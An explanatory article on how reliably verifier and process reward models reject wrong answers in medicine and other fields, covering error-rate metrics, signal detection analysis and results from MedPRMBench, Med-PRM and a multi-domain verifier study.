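# How reliably verifier models reject wrong answers in medicine and other specialised fields

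## What a verifier does and how its mistakes are counted

A verifier is a model or program that judges whether an answer, called the candidate and usually written by another model, is correct. Developers use verifiers to grade medical language models, to reward them during training, to choose among several drafts, and to block bad answers before anyone reads them. A verifier can accept a wrong candidate or reject a correct one. In medicine, the first mistake gives a clinician or patient a wrong answer that has been marked as correct.

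*Scaling Medical Reasoning Verification via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reprints an exam question that shows how this can happen. A 67-year-old man with bladder cancer has ringing in his ear and hearing loss a week after his first course of chemotherapy, and the examinee must choose how the drug that caused these symptoms acts against the cancer. A model picks the over-stabilising of microtubules (part of the cell's internal scaffolding), on the grounds that taxanes are known to damage hearing and work this way. Each step sounds medically plausible, but the answer is wrong because the standard drug for this cancer before surgery is cisplatin, which also damages hearing and works by cross-linking DNA.

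A verifier makes a false acceptance if it reads that chain, correctly recalls that taxanes can harm hearing, finds nothing else wrong and accepts the answer. The verifier that Zhang and colleagues built instead searched the medical literature for cisplatin's side effects and rejected the answer. They worry that judges working from memory alone "may validate erroneous reasoning".

### With an answer key and without one

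Much of what is called medical verification is easier than this because the verifier is given the correct answer. In *HuatuoGPT-o1, Towards Medical Complex Reasoning with LLMs*, Chen, Cai and colleagues (2024) turned multiple-choice exam questions into 40,000 open-ended questions, each with one known answer. They had GPT-4o compare a model's final answer with the known one, and used its verdicts in two stages of training. First, a model kept revising its reasoning until the verifier accepted the result, and the successful attempts became training examples. Later, in reinforcement learning, an accepted answer earned a reward of 1 and a rejected one 0.1.

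Plain text matching does this job poorly because medicine has many names for the same thing. The HuatuoGPT-o1 team checked 200 verdicts by hand and found that GPT-4o was right 96.5% of the time in the first stage and 94.5% in the second. A rule that looked for the key's exact wording was right 70.5% and 74.5% of the time. In *General-Reasoner*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a much smaller model to do the same kind of matching across physics, chemistry, finance and other subjects. In one of their examples, the key has 4.9 J and the student wrote 4.9 N·m, which is the same quantity. The rule-based checker rejected the student's answer, and the model accepted it.

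Those accuracy figures don't show whether a verifier's mistakes are correct answers rejected or wrong answers accepted. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, found that answer-matching rules mostly err by rejecting correct answers and that language models acting as judges mostly err by accepting wrong ones, with exceptions on both sides. Replacing a rule with a model may therefore raise accuracy and still let more wrong answers through.

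Even with an answer key, someone must decide how closely an answer has to match it. The judge's prompt in *Calibrated?* (2026), a study of medical question answering, counts "third-generation cephalosporin" as correct when the key is "ceftriaxone", which is one antibiotic in that class. An examiner who wanted the specific drug would mark that answer wrong. *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams* (2026) found that judges tended to accept answers that contained the expected information, even when other parts had significant defects. They also tended to reject answers that did not match the key, including some that were valid for the question as worded. The study attributes this second tendency to context lost when multiple-choice questions were converted to open ones, a conversion that HuatuoGPT-o1 also depends on.

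In clinical use, a verifier has no answer key, so it must judge the candidate answer for itself from the question and whatever it can look up. Researchers can still test such a verifier on exam questions by withholding the key from it. In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) give a model a medical image, a question and a candidate answer, and use the reference answer only afterwards, to mark the verdict right or wrong. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) ran the same kind of test on mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning in ordinary language, and found that stronger models' errors are harder to detect than weak models' errors. A verifier that reliably catches one model's errors may therefore do worse on those of its successor. An error rate measured when the verifier can see the key is also very weak evidence of how it will perform without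 one.

The people whose marks serve as the answer key don't always agree on which answers are correct. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions*, Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues (2026) asked ten physicians to mark short clinical answers with a reference answer on the screen. Agreement between pairs of physicians averaged a kappa of 0.612, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Some of what a study counts as false acceptance will therefore be disagreement among the human markers. The physicians could also abstain from giving a verdict, and did so more often on questions they found hard. Seven of the nine model graders abstained in at most 0.51% of evaluations, so in a clinic, where an abstention sends a case to a person, they would have sent almost none.

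### Steps, scores and thresholds

An outcome verifier judges the whole answer once, while a process reward model scores each step of the reasoning. The two can disagree and both be right. If the model in the bladder cancer case had named a taxane as the drug responsible and then picked the correct answer, DNA cross-linking, by luck, an outcome verifier should accept the answer and a process reward model should reject the faulty step. Gupta and Joshi point out that anyone who wants valid reasoning must count a correct answer reached through flawed steps as wrong.

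Checking every step gives a verifier more chances to catch an error, but also more chances to reject a correct step. If a verifier wrongly rejects 2% of correct steps, independently of one another, and rejects a chain whenever it rejects any step, it will reject 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%, of ten-step chains in which every step is correct.

Many verifiers produce a number before a verdict. The verifier that Zhang and colleagues trained ends its analysis by writing 1 for "no errors" or 0 for "errors", and its score is the probability it gives to the 1. *MedAdapter* (Shi, Xu and colleagues, 2024) trains a small model of 110 million parameters to score a proposed solution to a question between 0 and 1. *MedPRMBench* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is a test set for step-level checking in medicine. In it, a process reward model gives each step a probability of being correct, and anything under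 0.5 counts as a rejection.

That cut-off is the rejection boundary, and there is no inherent reason to set it at 0.5. A verifier that writes only yes or no also has a boundary, set implicitly by its training and the wording of its prompt, as the cephalosporin instruction shows. Best-of-N selection, which MedAdapter uses, has no rejection boundary. It samples N answers to one question and keeps the one with the highest score, even if all N are wrong.

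Developers can adapt a general model to a field in several ways. They can continue its training on medical text, changing all its weights or only a few. They can leave the model unchanged and train a small scorer beside it, as Shi and colleagues did. They can supply documents, either as a fixed set at the start or, as with Zhang and colleagues' verifier, through searches the model runs as it works. They can also write the field's standards into the prompt. Training often uses an answer key. Shi and colleagues used one to label the candidates their scorer learned from, though the scorer works without it afterwards.

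### Counting the mistakes

If 200 of 1,000 candidate answers are wrong, the base error rate (the share of wrong answers before any checking) is 20%. In this example, a verifier accepts 30% of the wrong answers and 90% of the correct ones.

| | Correct candidates | Wrong candidates | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier accepts | 720 | 60 (false acceptances) | 780 |
| Verifier rejects | 80 (false rejections) | 140 | 220 |
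| Total | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |

Each column gives one error rate. The verifier accepted 60 of the 200 wrong candidates, a false acceptance rate of 30%, and rejected 80 of the 800 correct ones, a false rejection rate of 10%. Together, these rates are the verifier's operating point.

Plain accuracy here is 86%, only six points above the 80% that a verifier would score by accepting everything. Balanced accuracy averages the share of correct candidates accepted (90%) and the share of wrong candidates rejected (70%), which gives 80%. On this measure, a verifier that accepts everything gets 50%, the same as a coin toss. Work on training often uses the Youden index, which is 1 minus both error rates, or 0.6 here, and carries the same information as balanced accuracy on another scale. Gupta and Joshi explain that the index matters for training because, if the verifier's mistakes depend only on whether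 an answer is correct, they multiply the learning signal by the index.

A clinician who sees only the accepted answers needs a different number, the selective error, which is the share of accepted answers that are wrong. In the top row, 60 of the 780 accepted answers are wrong, so the selective error is 7.7%.

Now give the same verifier a harder set of questions, on which half the candidates are wrong. It accepts 150 of the 500 wrong answers and 450 of the 500 correct ones, and the selective error is 150 out of 600, or 25%. Nothing about the verifier has changed. Its false acceptance rate is still 30% and its balanced accuracy still 80%, but one accepted answer in four is now wrong. In general, with base error rate *e*, false acceptance rate *F* and a share *H* of correct answers accepted:

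selective error = *eF* / (*eF* + (1 − *e*)*H*)

An acceptance multiplies the odds that an answer is correct by *H*/*F*, which is 3 for this verifier. Odds of 4 to 1 become 12 to 1, and even odds become 3 to 1. Selective error on easy questions can therefore be low mostly because the model that wrote the answers was usually right.

Running the verifier twice can leave more than 9% (30% of 30%) of the wrong answers accepted. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) explains why. Its model lets the chance of false acceptance vary from case to case, and includes some errors that the answering model tends to make and the verifier almost never catches. In the extreme case, the verifier always accepts the same 60 of 200 wrong answers and always rejects the other 140, so 30% survive whether it runs once or ten times.

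Coverage can mean either the share of candidates that a verifier accepts, which is 78% in the first example and 60% in the second, or the share on which it gives a usable verdict. Studies treat unusable outputs differently. Zhou and colleagues count each one as half an acceptance. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) dropped them in *Beyond Accuracy*, where they made up only nine of 4,560 judgments. If a verifier often fails to finish, this choice could change the false acceptance rate considerably.

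The names for these mistakes are even more confusing, because papers differ on which outcome counts as positive. Jin and colleagues treat "correct" as the positive class, so their false positive is a wrong answer that the verifier accepted. *Beyond Accuracy* treats rejection as the positive outcome, so a "hit" is an error caught and a "false alarm" is a correct answer rejected. *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (2026), which compares model judges with clinicians on whether a medical chatbot's answers are complete, uses "false positive" for an answer that the judge marked incomplete and the clinician approved. A false positive rate of 5% can therefore mean that few bad answers are accepted or that few good ones are rejected. The main score in MedPRMBench averages two F1 scores (each a blend of precision and recall), one with wrong steps as the positive class and one with correct steps. This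 average penalises both kinds of mistake but does not show which kind a verifier makes.

### Moving the line and telling answers apart

Training a verifier for a field can change its discrimination, meaning how well its scores separate correct candidates from wrong ones, and its threshold for accepting a candidate. The false acceptance rate alone does not show which of these changed.

Suppose a verifier's scores for wrong answers follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and its scores for correct answers follow a normal distribution with mean 1.5 and the same standard deviation. With the threshold at 0.75, halfway between the means, the verifier accepts 23% of wrong answers and rejects 23% of correct ones. If the threshold is lowered to 0 and the scores stay the same, it accepts 50% of wrong answers and rejects 7% of correct ones.

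Signal detection theory, which began with people trying to pick out faint signals from noise, has a measure for each of the two. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) gives the standard formulas:

*d′* = z(*H*) − z(*F*)  and  *c* = −½ [z(*H*) + z(*F*)]

Here z converts a proportion into the matching point on the standard normal curve, and *H* and *F* are again the shares of correct and wrong answers accepted. At the first threshold, *d′* is 0.75 − (−0.75) = 1.5 and *c* is 0. At the second, *d′* is 1.5 − 0 = 1.5 and *c* is −0.75. Discrimination is the same at both thresholds, but the criterion shifts towards acceptance at the second.

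Suppose a second verifier is better, giving correct answers an average score of 2.5 instead of 1.5, and its developers happen to have set the threshold at 0.5.

| Verifier | Threshold | False acceptance | False rejection | Selective error if 20% are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First (*d′* = 1.5) | 0.75 | 23% | 23% | 6.8% |
| First (*d′* = 1.5) | 0 | 50% | 7% | 11.8% |
| Second (*d′* = 2.5) | 0.5 | 31% | 2% | 7.3% |
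| Second (*d′* = 2.5) | 1.75 | 4% | 23% | 1.3% |

A paper that reports each model at its default setting would compare the first and third rows, where the better verifier looks worse because it accepts 31% of wrong answers and the other accepts 23%. When the better verifier's threshold is set to 1.75, both verifiers accept 77% of correct answers, and its false acceptance rate drops to 4%. Comparing verifiers at the same acceptance rate for correct answers is called a matched comparison, and it is the fair way to test whether one rejects wrong answers better than another. Without it, a training method that only makes a model reject more answers can be mistaken for one that improves its medical knowledge.

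A verifier's criterion for rejecting an answer can shift without any training. In *Beyond Accuracy*, five language models audited restaurant recommendations against a customer's stated requirements. The recommendation and the evidence stayed fixed while the assistant's account of its own checking grew more elaborate. The auditors caught 99.3% of planted errors with no account and 100% with the most elaborate one, but the most susceptible model went from rejecting 58% of correct recommendations to rejecting 96%. *Beyond Accuracy* attributes this to a shift in the criterion. That is plausible, but the auditors were already catching nearly every error, so greater suspicion could hardly raise the catch rate. The data therefore cannot show how much the auditors' ability to tell correct recommendations from incorrect ones also changed.

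A verifier's scores for correct and wrong answers seldom form two bell curves of equal width. The ROC curve plots the share of correct answers accepted against the share of wrong answers accepted at every possible threshold. The area under it measures discrimination without assuming any particular shape for the scores. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) covers the case in which one group of scores is more spread out than the other, where *d′* from a single threshold is no longer enough. Two verifiers' curves can then cross, and which verifier is better depends on the share of correct answers accepted at the point of comparison. For clinical use, the comparison should use a share that would be acceptable in a clinic.

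A matched comparison also requires a threshold that can be adjusted. A verifier that returns only accept or reject gives a single point on its curve. If it also gives a confidence rating, each level of confidence can serve as a threshold and yield another point. Without confidence ratings, the comparison is clear only when one verifier accepts fewer wrong answers and rejects no more correct ones. If one accepts fewer wrong answers but rejects more correct ones, the two rates cannot show whether it is better at telling them apart or just stricter.

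## Step-by-step checking of medical reasoning: the MedPRMBench tests

A process reward model learns to score reasoning steps from thousands of examples already marked right or wrong. In mathematics, researchers first paid people to mark the steps, then found a cheaper method, called rollouts, that doesn't require anyone to read them. A model finishes the problem several times from a given step, and the step's mark depends on how often the model reaches the known answer. A "hard" label counts the step as correct if any attempt succeeds, and a "soft" label is the share of attempts that succeed.

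In *Med-PRM*, Yun, Sohn and colleagues (2025) argue that rollouts undervalue good medical reasoning. If a question is too hard for the model, its attempts will fail even when they start from sound reasoning. In one of their examples, a model correctly suspects thyroid eye disease in its first two steps, then wrongly blames the eye symptoms on overactive sympathetic nerves and picks the wrong answer. Rollout labelling marked down the two good steps as well.

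### How Med-PRM learned to score steps

Yun and colleagues used another language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, to mark every reasoning step 1 or 0. Along with each chain of reasoning, they gave it the question, the correct answer, and passages retrieved from clinical guidelines, textbooks and other medical references. Labelling the whole training set cost about $20.

They then trained Llama-3.1-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, to reproduce those labels. After each step, the model predicts a plus or a minus, and the probability it assigns to the plus is the step's score. The chain's score is its lowest step score. The finished verifier, Med-PRM, checks a new chain using the question and a fixed set of retrieved passages, without an answer key.

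To test the labels, one physician and two medical students marked 180 steps from six questions by hand. The correlation between Gemini's labels and theirs (1 would be perfect) was 0.74 on the easier questions and 0.71 on the harder ones. For soft rollout labels, it fell from 0.64 on the easier questions to 0.34 on the harder ones, and for hard rollout labels from 0.70 to 0.31. Six questions is a very small sample, but the drop on harder questions is consistent with the argument against rollout labels.

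The prompt for Gemini may also have introduced bias. It describes the task as assessing "wrong solutions" and requires a 0 for any explanation that does not match the correct answer. A verifier trained on these labels could easily become too strict.

Yun and colleagues mainly tested Med-PRM by having it choose among 64 answers to the same question. When Llama-3.1-8B wrote the answers, choosing the most common one gave an average accuracy of 70.0% over seven medical test sets, and choosing the one Med-PRM scored highest gave 72.4%. Verifiers trained on rollout labels did worse than both, at 69.0% with soft labels and 67.5% with hard labels. These figures don't measure how often a verifier accepts a wrong answer.

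### Planting errors in medical reasoning

MedPRMBench, which Zheng and colleagues released in April 2026 and later revised, measures which wrong steps a verifier catches. They took questions from seven public medical collections and kept those that GPT-4o-mini got wrong in at least half of eight attempts. Each question needed a correct chain of reasoning as a starting point. Experts had already written the chains for one collection of case reports. Frontier models wrote the rest, of which the researchers kept only those that reached the right answer.

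Three language models then rewrote the chains to include 14 types of error, such as a missing safety check or a fact that does not apply to the patient. A program compared each original chain with its rewritten version and recorded which steps had changed. The test set has 6,500 questions, each with a correct chain and a corrupted one, for a total of 113,910 labelled steps. A corrupted chain averages just under ten steps, of which about three are wrong.

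Eighty-six physicians from top-tier Chinese hospitals reviewed the material, and a second physician nearly always checked the first one's work. They judged the reference reasoning itself wrong in 12.2% of records overall and in 17.7% of those with expert-written reasoning. When pairs of physicians independently marked the same 1,000 cases, they agreed on 84.7% of steps (kappa 0.69). Agreement was decent but imperfect, so some of a verifier's apparent mistakes will be judgements that a reasonable physician might share.

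Zheng and colleagues kept a physician's correction only if at least two of three language models supported it, and dropped 1,600 cases that failed this check. The models used included GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which the benchmark also tests. The test set therefore lacks many cases on which physicians and these models disagreed, which may inflate the models' scores as verifiers.

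### Right answers with wrong reasoning

In one test case, the correct diagnosis is immature teratoma, a kind of tumour. Step 5 of the corrupted chain cites a result for AFP, a blood protein used as a tumour marker, but the case contains no such result. Steps 8 and 9 rely on the invented result, yet the chain still ends with the right diagnosis. A clinician who read the reasoning would be misled about the patient's test results.

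Models also produce right answers with unreliable reasoning when nobody has tampered with the reasoning. In *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026) edited exam questions by changing a patient's age or sex, negating a finding or reversing a word for severity. Across 11 open models, in 72.9% of cases the new reasoning did not mention the change and the answer stayed the same. For example, when asked which drug prevents chronic mountain sickness, Llama-3.1-8B wrote about acute mountain sickness and gave the same drug as before.

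Two clinicians reviewed 197 edited questions and found the unchanged answer still defensible in 98.5% of them, but the written reasoning often addressed a different question from the one asked. When Xu and colleagues also corrupted the reasoning itself and had the models continue from there, accuracy stayed about the same. A step-level verifier can reject a bad explanation of a good answer, but its approval of every step doesn't show that the model reached its answer by those steps.

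Zheng and colleagues selected 700 of their cases in which the planted error leaves the final answer unchanged. Nine frontier models scored an average of 1.5 points lower on these cases than on the full test. The selection also favoured hard questions and errors with low severity scores, so the unchanged answers may not explain the lower scores.

### What general and medical models catch

Zheng and colleagues prompted 20 language models to act as critics and mark each reasoning step as correct or wrong. The five medical models caught 35.3% of the wrong steps on average, six open reasoning models caught 59.3%, and nine frontier models caught 71.1%. The frontier group was GPT-5.2 and 5.4, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen3-Max, GLM-4.7, and DeepSeek's R1, V3.1 and V3.2. Several of these companies have released newer models since.

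The table adds the second rate needed to define the operating point for some of the critics and for two trained process reward models, all measured on the corrupted chains. PRMScore is the benchmark's average of two F1 scores. Balanced accuracy is calculated from the first two columns.

| Verifier | Wrong steps caught | Correct steps accepted | Balanced accuracy | PRMScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
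| GPT-5.4 | 79.0% | 74.3% | 77% | 75.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 82.5% | 69.1% | 76% | 73.7 |
| QwQ-32B (open reasoning model) | 85.7% | 15.9% | 51% | 39.0 |
| HuatuoGPT-o1-8B (medical model) | 39.9% | 75.8% | 58% | 57.9 |
| Meditron3-8B (medical model) | 9.7% | 96.4% | 53% | 46.8 |
| Med-PRM-Reward | 83.8% | 39.9% | 62% | 56.1 |
| The benchmark's own 8B verifier | 75.7% | 95.2% | 85% | 86.6 |

QwQ-32B catches more wrong steps than any other model here because it rejects nearly every step, which gives it a false acceptance rate of 14%. Meditron3-8B accepts nearly every step, and its false acceptance rate is 90%. Both are close to chance at telling correct steps from wrong ones.

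The open reasoning models caught 24 percentage points more of the wrong steps than the medical models did, yet their average PRMScore was slightly lower, at 53.8 against 54.8. Most of their apparent advantage in detecting errors again comes from rejecting steps more readily.

The groups also differ in ways unrelated to medicine. The medical models have 8 or 9 billion parameters, while four of the six open reasoning models have 32 or 70 billion. One of the medical models, HuatuoGPT-o1, also had reasoning training. It catches 39.9% of wrong steps, compared with 60.4% for Qwen3-8B, a general reasoning model of the same size, but their PRMScores are 57.9 and 57.5. A fair test of medical training would compare a medical model with the general model it started from. At least two of the medical models build on Llama-3.1-8B, but Zheng and colleagues did not test that model as a critic. These averages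 therefore can't show whether medical training makes a model a better or worse verifier.

The frontier models are better at telling correct steps from wrong ones. The best of them catch most wrong steps and accept about 70% or more of correct ones. Small differences between their scores mean little. On a subset of 800 questions, with a different output format, four of them scored 79 to 81 instead of 72 to 76, and GLM-4.7 moved from last of the four to second. Asking the same model five times barely changed its score.

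### The two trained verifiers

Med-PRM-Reward, the released version of Yun and colleagues' verifier, catches 83.8% of wrong steps but rejects 60.1% of correct ones. One reason may be the strict labels it was trained on. Another may be missing evidence, because Med-PRM was trained to read retrieved passages along with each question, and the test format that Zheng and colleagues describe includes only the question and the reasoning chain. The result may therefore understate how well the verifier performs when it has those passages.

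Zheng and colleagues also trained their own verifier, starting from Qwen3-8B and using correct and corrupted chains for another 6,870 questions. It accepts 24% of wrong steps, slightly more than GPT-5.4, but rejects only 5% of correct steps, compared with 26% for GPT-5.4. Unlike the other models, it was trained on errors planted in the same way as those in the test, which gave it a large advantage.

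The verifier judges whole chains better than its step-level rates suggest. If it rejected 4.8% of correct steps at random, it would wrongly flag a step in about a third of the fully correct chains, which average 8.4 steps. It did so in only 2.0% of them. Most of its false rejections fall on correct steps in chains that also contain errors. It also flagged the first wrong step in 92.3% of corrupted chains, so rejecting every chain with a flagged step would let through at most 7.7% of the corrupted ones.

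A smaller version, built on Qwen3-4B and trained on the same data, has almost the same PRMScore as the larger model (86.4 against 86.6). It catches more of the wrong steps, 83.0% against 75.7%, but also raises false alarms on more of the fully correct chains, 6.0% against 2.0%.

The 8B verifier's catch rate also varies a great deal with the type of error.

| Planted error | Share of wrong steps caught |
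|---|---|
| A necessary earlier step deleted | 53.4% |
| A medical fact replaced with a false one | 67.2% |
| A safety check removed | 68.8% |
| A contradiction between steps | 71.3% |
| Cause and effect, or the order of events, reversed | 73.6% |
| The patient's circumstances ignored | 81.0% |
| Too few possible diagnoses considered | 84.9% |
| An overconfident claim added | 86.3% |
| A finding invented | 86.4% |
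| A circular argument | 91.5% |
| A redundant step added | 94.6% |
| A distracting detail added | 95.5% |
| Reasonable alternatives dismissed | 96.8% |
| A number altered | 97.5% |

Two of the three hardest error types are omissions. For example, a chain may recommend a CT scan with contrast dye without considering the patient's kidney function. It may contain no false sentence, so a verifier has to know that the check belongs there to notice the mistake. The verifier accepts nearly half of the steps with a missing prerequisite and nearly a third of those with a missing safety check, which are among the errors a clinic would most want it to catch.

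### What physician review and safety examples changed

Zheng and colleagues tested the value of the physicians' review by training the 8B verifier three times with the reviewed labels and three times with the unreviewed ones. Without review, the verifier caught 70.1% of wrong steps instead of 76.7%, and false alarms on fully correct chains rose from 2.1% to 5.6%. Within corrupted chains, it accepted slightly more of the correct steps (96.3% instead of 94.3%), so some of the drop in wrong steps caught came from leniency. But the area under the ROC curve also fell, by 0.8 points. Review therefore gave the verifier a better operating point and made it somewhat better at distinguishing correct steps from wrong ones.

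Another experiment compared two verifiers trained on the same number of questions, one with no safety-error examples and the other with nearly all of them. The second caught 20.2 percentage points more of the safety errors, but its false alarms on fully correct chains were 1.6 points higher. In the same comparison for prerequisite errors, the verifier trained with the examples caught 7.4 points more of the errors and raised 1.3 points more false alarms. A developer might well accept these small increases in false alarms to catch more errors.

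It is hard to tell whether the safety examples made the verifier better at distinguishing correct steps from wrong ones. For chains with a safety error, the area under the ROC curve rose by only 0.2 points, which would be expected if the verifier had mainly become stricter. But that area is calculated over every step in those chains, so it would barely change if the verifier had improved only on the safety steps. PRMScore rose by 0.6 points, which on its own doesn't show the 20-point change in how often the verifier catches safety errors.

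### Moving between medicine and mathematics

Developers who reuse a process reward model from mathematics, where such models have existed for longer, may find that it misses most clinical errors. Zheng and colleagues tried six and reported medical results for the three that had first come close to their published mathematics scores. The best, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, caught 31.7% of the clinical errors and accepted 94.5% of correct steps. The other two caught about 5% of the errors.

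The benchmark's own verifier accepts 95.2% of correct steps, almost the same share as the mathematical verifier, and catches 75.7% of wrong ones. A difference in strictness therefore can't explain the gap in how many wrong steps the two catch. The mathematical verifier's PRMScore of 62.7 is still higher than that of any of the five medical models that acted as critics, which knew the field but had been trained to answer questions rather than check steps.

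The medical verifier did surprisingly well on mathematics. Although it was trained without any labelled mathematical steps, it ranked fourth of ten process reward models on two mathematical benchmarks, ProcessBench and PRMBench. Much of this ability probably came from Qwen3-8B's earlier training. When Zheng and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on the same medical data, it did slightly better than the Qwen verifier on medicine but scored 25.2 on ProcessBench, compared with the Qwen verifier's 55.3.

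PRMBench also compares the same model, Qwen3-8B, before and after training. At the usual threshold of 0.5, the untrained model rejected nearly every step, including 97.5% of the wrong ones and 90.0% of the correct ones. The trained model accepted 97.8% of the correct steps but caught only 24.7% of the wrong ones.

Zheng and colleagues therefore lowered the untrained model's threshold until it accepted as many correct steps as the trained one. They split the data into five parts, set the threshold on four and tested it on the fifth, rotating until every part had been tested. With both models accepting about 98% of correct steps, the untrained one caught 7.6% of the wrong ones, or 8.5% with a shorter prompt, while the trained one caught 24.7%. Training also raised the area under the ROC curve from about 65% to 78.6%. It had made the model better at telling correct steps from wrong ones, as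 well as moving its threshold.

That result doesn't prove that the improvement came from using medical examples in particular. Labelled steps from another field, or from many fields at once, might have helped as much, but the experiment had no such control. At this operating point, the trained verifier still accepts three out of four wrong steps.

### Planted errors and natural ones

The main objection to all of these medical results is that the errors are artificial. Language models inserted them on instruction, and the mistakes models make on their own may look different. A verifier could score well by learning to recognise the style of inserted errors.

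Zheng and colleagues ran two tests that give this objection some support. First, they trained a very simple classifier that weighs the words in a single step, without access to the question or the rest of the chain. On correct and wrong steps matched for length and position, it had an area under the ROC curve of 75.2%, where chance is 50%, so the wording alone carries a good deal of information about whether a step is correct.

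Second, they replaced each question with an unrelated one and left the reasoning as it was. The 8B verifier gave the same verdict on 96.7% of steps. The figure was 96.6% even for steps whose planted error was to ignore the patient's circumstances. Some steps state general medical facts and should get the same verdict whatever the question, but a verifier that was checking the reasoning against the patient's case should have changed its verdicts more often. This may be the paper's most worrying result for clinical use, because reasoning that is otherwise sound is dangerous when it is about the wrong patient.

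In a third comparison, the verifier caught 81.3% of the wrong steps in expert-written chains and 69.1% in model-written ones. This seems to point the other way, suggesting that the verifier isn't simply spotting tampered-with machine text. But models wrote the planted errors in both kinds of chain, so the wrong step in an expert's chain may stand out because a machine wrote it and a person wrote the rest.

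ProcessBench provides better evidence in the verifier's favour, because its annotators located errors in existing solutions instead of planting them. The verifier caught 53.1% of these errors and accepted 95.4% of correct steps. Its training on planted errors therefore carries over to some natural ones, at least in mathematics.

It did less well with natural medical answers. Zheng and colleagues used it to choose among 64 answers to each exam question, testing six combinations of three answer-writing models and two question sets. In five of the six, taking the highest-scoring answer was less accurate than taking the most common one, by as much as 5.7 points. Weighting the vote by the scores helped in all six, but only by 0.2 to 1.1 points, and only one of those gains was statistically significant.

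Med-PRM did better at this despite its much lower PRMScore. When Llama-3.1-8B answered questions from MedQA, a set of US medical licensing exam questions, Med-PRM's top choice was right 77.0% of the time, compared with 74.9% for the majority vote. The top choice of the benchmark's own verifier was right 73.1% of the time, compared with 75.1% for the majority vote. Med-PRM may have done better because it was trained on mistakes that models made while trying to answer questions. But it also used retrieved passages, so the comparison is suggestive at best.

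In *EVIGEN*, Li, Burre and colleagues (2026) tested one verifier on both planted and natural errors. Their system reads a patient's health records, predicts an outcome such as death within a year, and writes a rationale that quotes the records. To train a verifier for these rationales, they had GPT-4o-mini corrupt several steps at a time, for instance by inventing a finding or altering a number. On errors of this kind, the verifier's area under the ROC curve was 97.8%, and it scored the original rationale above a corrupted version 98.8% of the time.

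They then had Llama-3.1-70B write ten rationales for each of 300 patients, with no planted errors, and ranked each set of ten by the verifier's score. GPT-4o judged whether each rationale was faithful, meaning that its reasoning followed from the quoted evidence and added no new facts. It judged 42.3% of the last-ranked rationales faithful, compared with 54.1% of the rest. The difference is probably real (95% confidence interval 5.7 to 17.6 points), but small for a verifier that had looked almost flawless. GPT-4o also judged 43% of the verifier's first-ranked rationales unfaithful.

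The test may explain some of the drop. GPT-4o checked only whether the reasoning was coherent, while the verifier had also learned to detect other faults, such as a quotation credited to the wrong document. Ten rationales for the same patient may also differ less from one another than an original rationale does from a copy with several planted errors. Li and colleagues call their verifier a preliminary screening tool, which seems fair.

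Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025) found a similar contrast in *Process-Supervised Reward Models for Verifying Clinical Note Generation*. Their verifier distinguished reference notes from notes containing errors with 98.8% accuracy, but it picked the notes that physicians preferred with 56.2% accuracy. This is weaker evidence, since a physician can prefer a note for reasons other than its accuracy.

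The most helpful test, which Zheng and colleagues name, would use errors that models made on their own and physicians then marked. The 180 hand-marked steps from Med-PRM come closest to this, but Yun and colleagues used them to check the labels that Gemini wrote when given the correct answer, not the verifier trained on those labels.

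## What happens when a verifier is trained for one field or moved to another

*Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025) used mistakes that models made on their own in 14 fields, including health, law and engineering. Tests with planted errors don't show how a verifier handles such mistakes, and tests in medicine and mathematics cover only two subjects. The study trained four kinds of verifier from the same starting model and compared them on the same questions.

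The questions came from MMLU-Pro, a college-level multiple-choice benchmark. Llama-3.1-8B wrote up to 16 step-by-step answers to each of 5,750 training questions, 84,098 in total. The final answers were checked against the answer key, and a larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, marked the individual steps.

### Four kinds of verifier

Whether it judges outcomes or steps, a verifier can return a score directly, which makes it discriminative, or write a critique before its verdict, which makes it generative. Lee and colleagues trained all four combinations:

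- A discriminative outcome verifier reads the whole chain and returns one probability that the answer is correct.
- A discriminative process verifier returns a probability after each step, and the lowest one becomes the chain's score.
- A generative outcome verifier writes a critique of the whole solution and ends with yes or no. Its score is the probability it gives to "yes", averaged over ten critiques.
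- A generative process verifier marks each step in writing, stops at the first mistake, and then gives an overall yes or no, which is scored in the same way.

On mathematics, as in earlier research, discriminative verifiers that judged steps did better than those that judged outcomes, and generative verifiers did better than both. The pattern was different across the 14 fields. The table shows how often each verifier chose a correct answer when it picked the best of 16 answers written by each of five models.

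| Method of choosing | SmolLM3-3B | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most common answer | 48.4% | 55.0% | 57.5% | 62.5% | 72.0% |
| Discriminative outcome | 61.1% | 61.9% | 64.9% | 68.0% | 72.2% |
| Discriminative process | 60.3% | 61.3% | 64.9% | 68.0% | 72.6% |
| Generative outcome | 65.3% | 64.6% | 70.0% | 70.1% | 76.0% |
| Generative process | 59.7% | 62.2% | 64.3% | 67.4% | 73.8% |

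The generative outcome verifier scores highest in every column, though it takes over 100 times as long per chain as the discriminative verifiers. Lee and colleagues call the generative process verifier uncompetitive, which is a little harsh, because its average is level with those of the two discriminative verifiers when there are 16 answers to choose from. It falls behind when there are fewer answers, averaging 60.9% with four, against 62.5% for the discriminative outcome verifier.

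### Medicine, law and training on a single field

Lee and colleagues then tested the verifiers trained on MMLU-Pro on two sets of exam questions, MedQA for medicine and LEXam for law. They used answers only from SmolLM3-3B and Gemma-2-9B, because the other models' results were poor even compared with random guessing. On both exams, the generative verifiers clearly beat the discriminative ones. The generative outcome verifier beat the generative process verifier on SmolLM3's answers and roughly tied with it on Gemma's. The generative outcome verifier also came first on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions.

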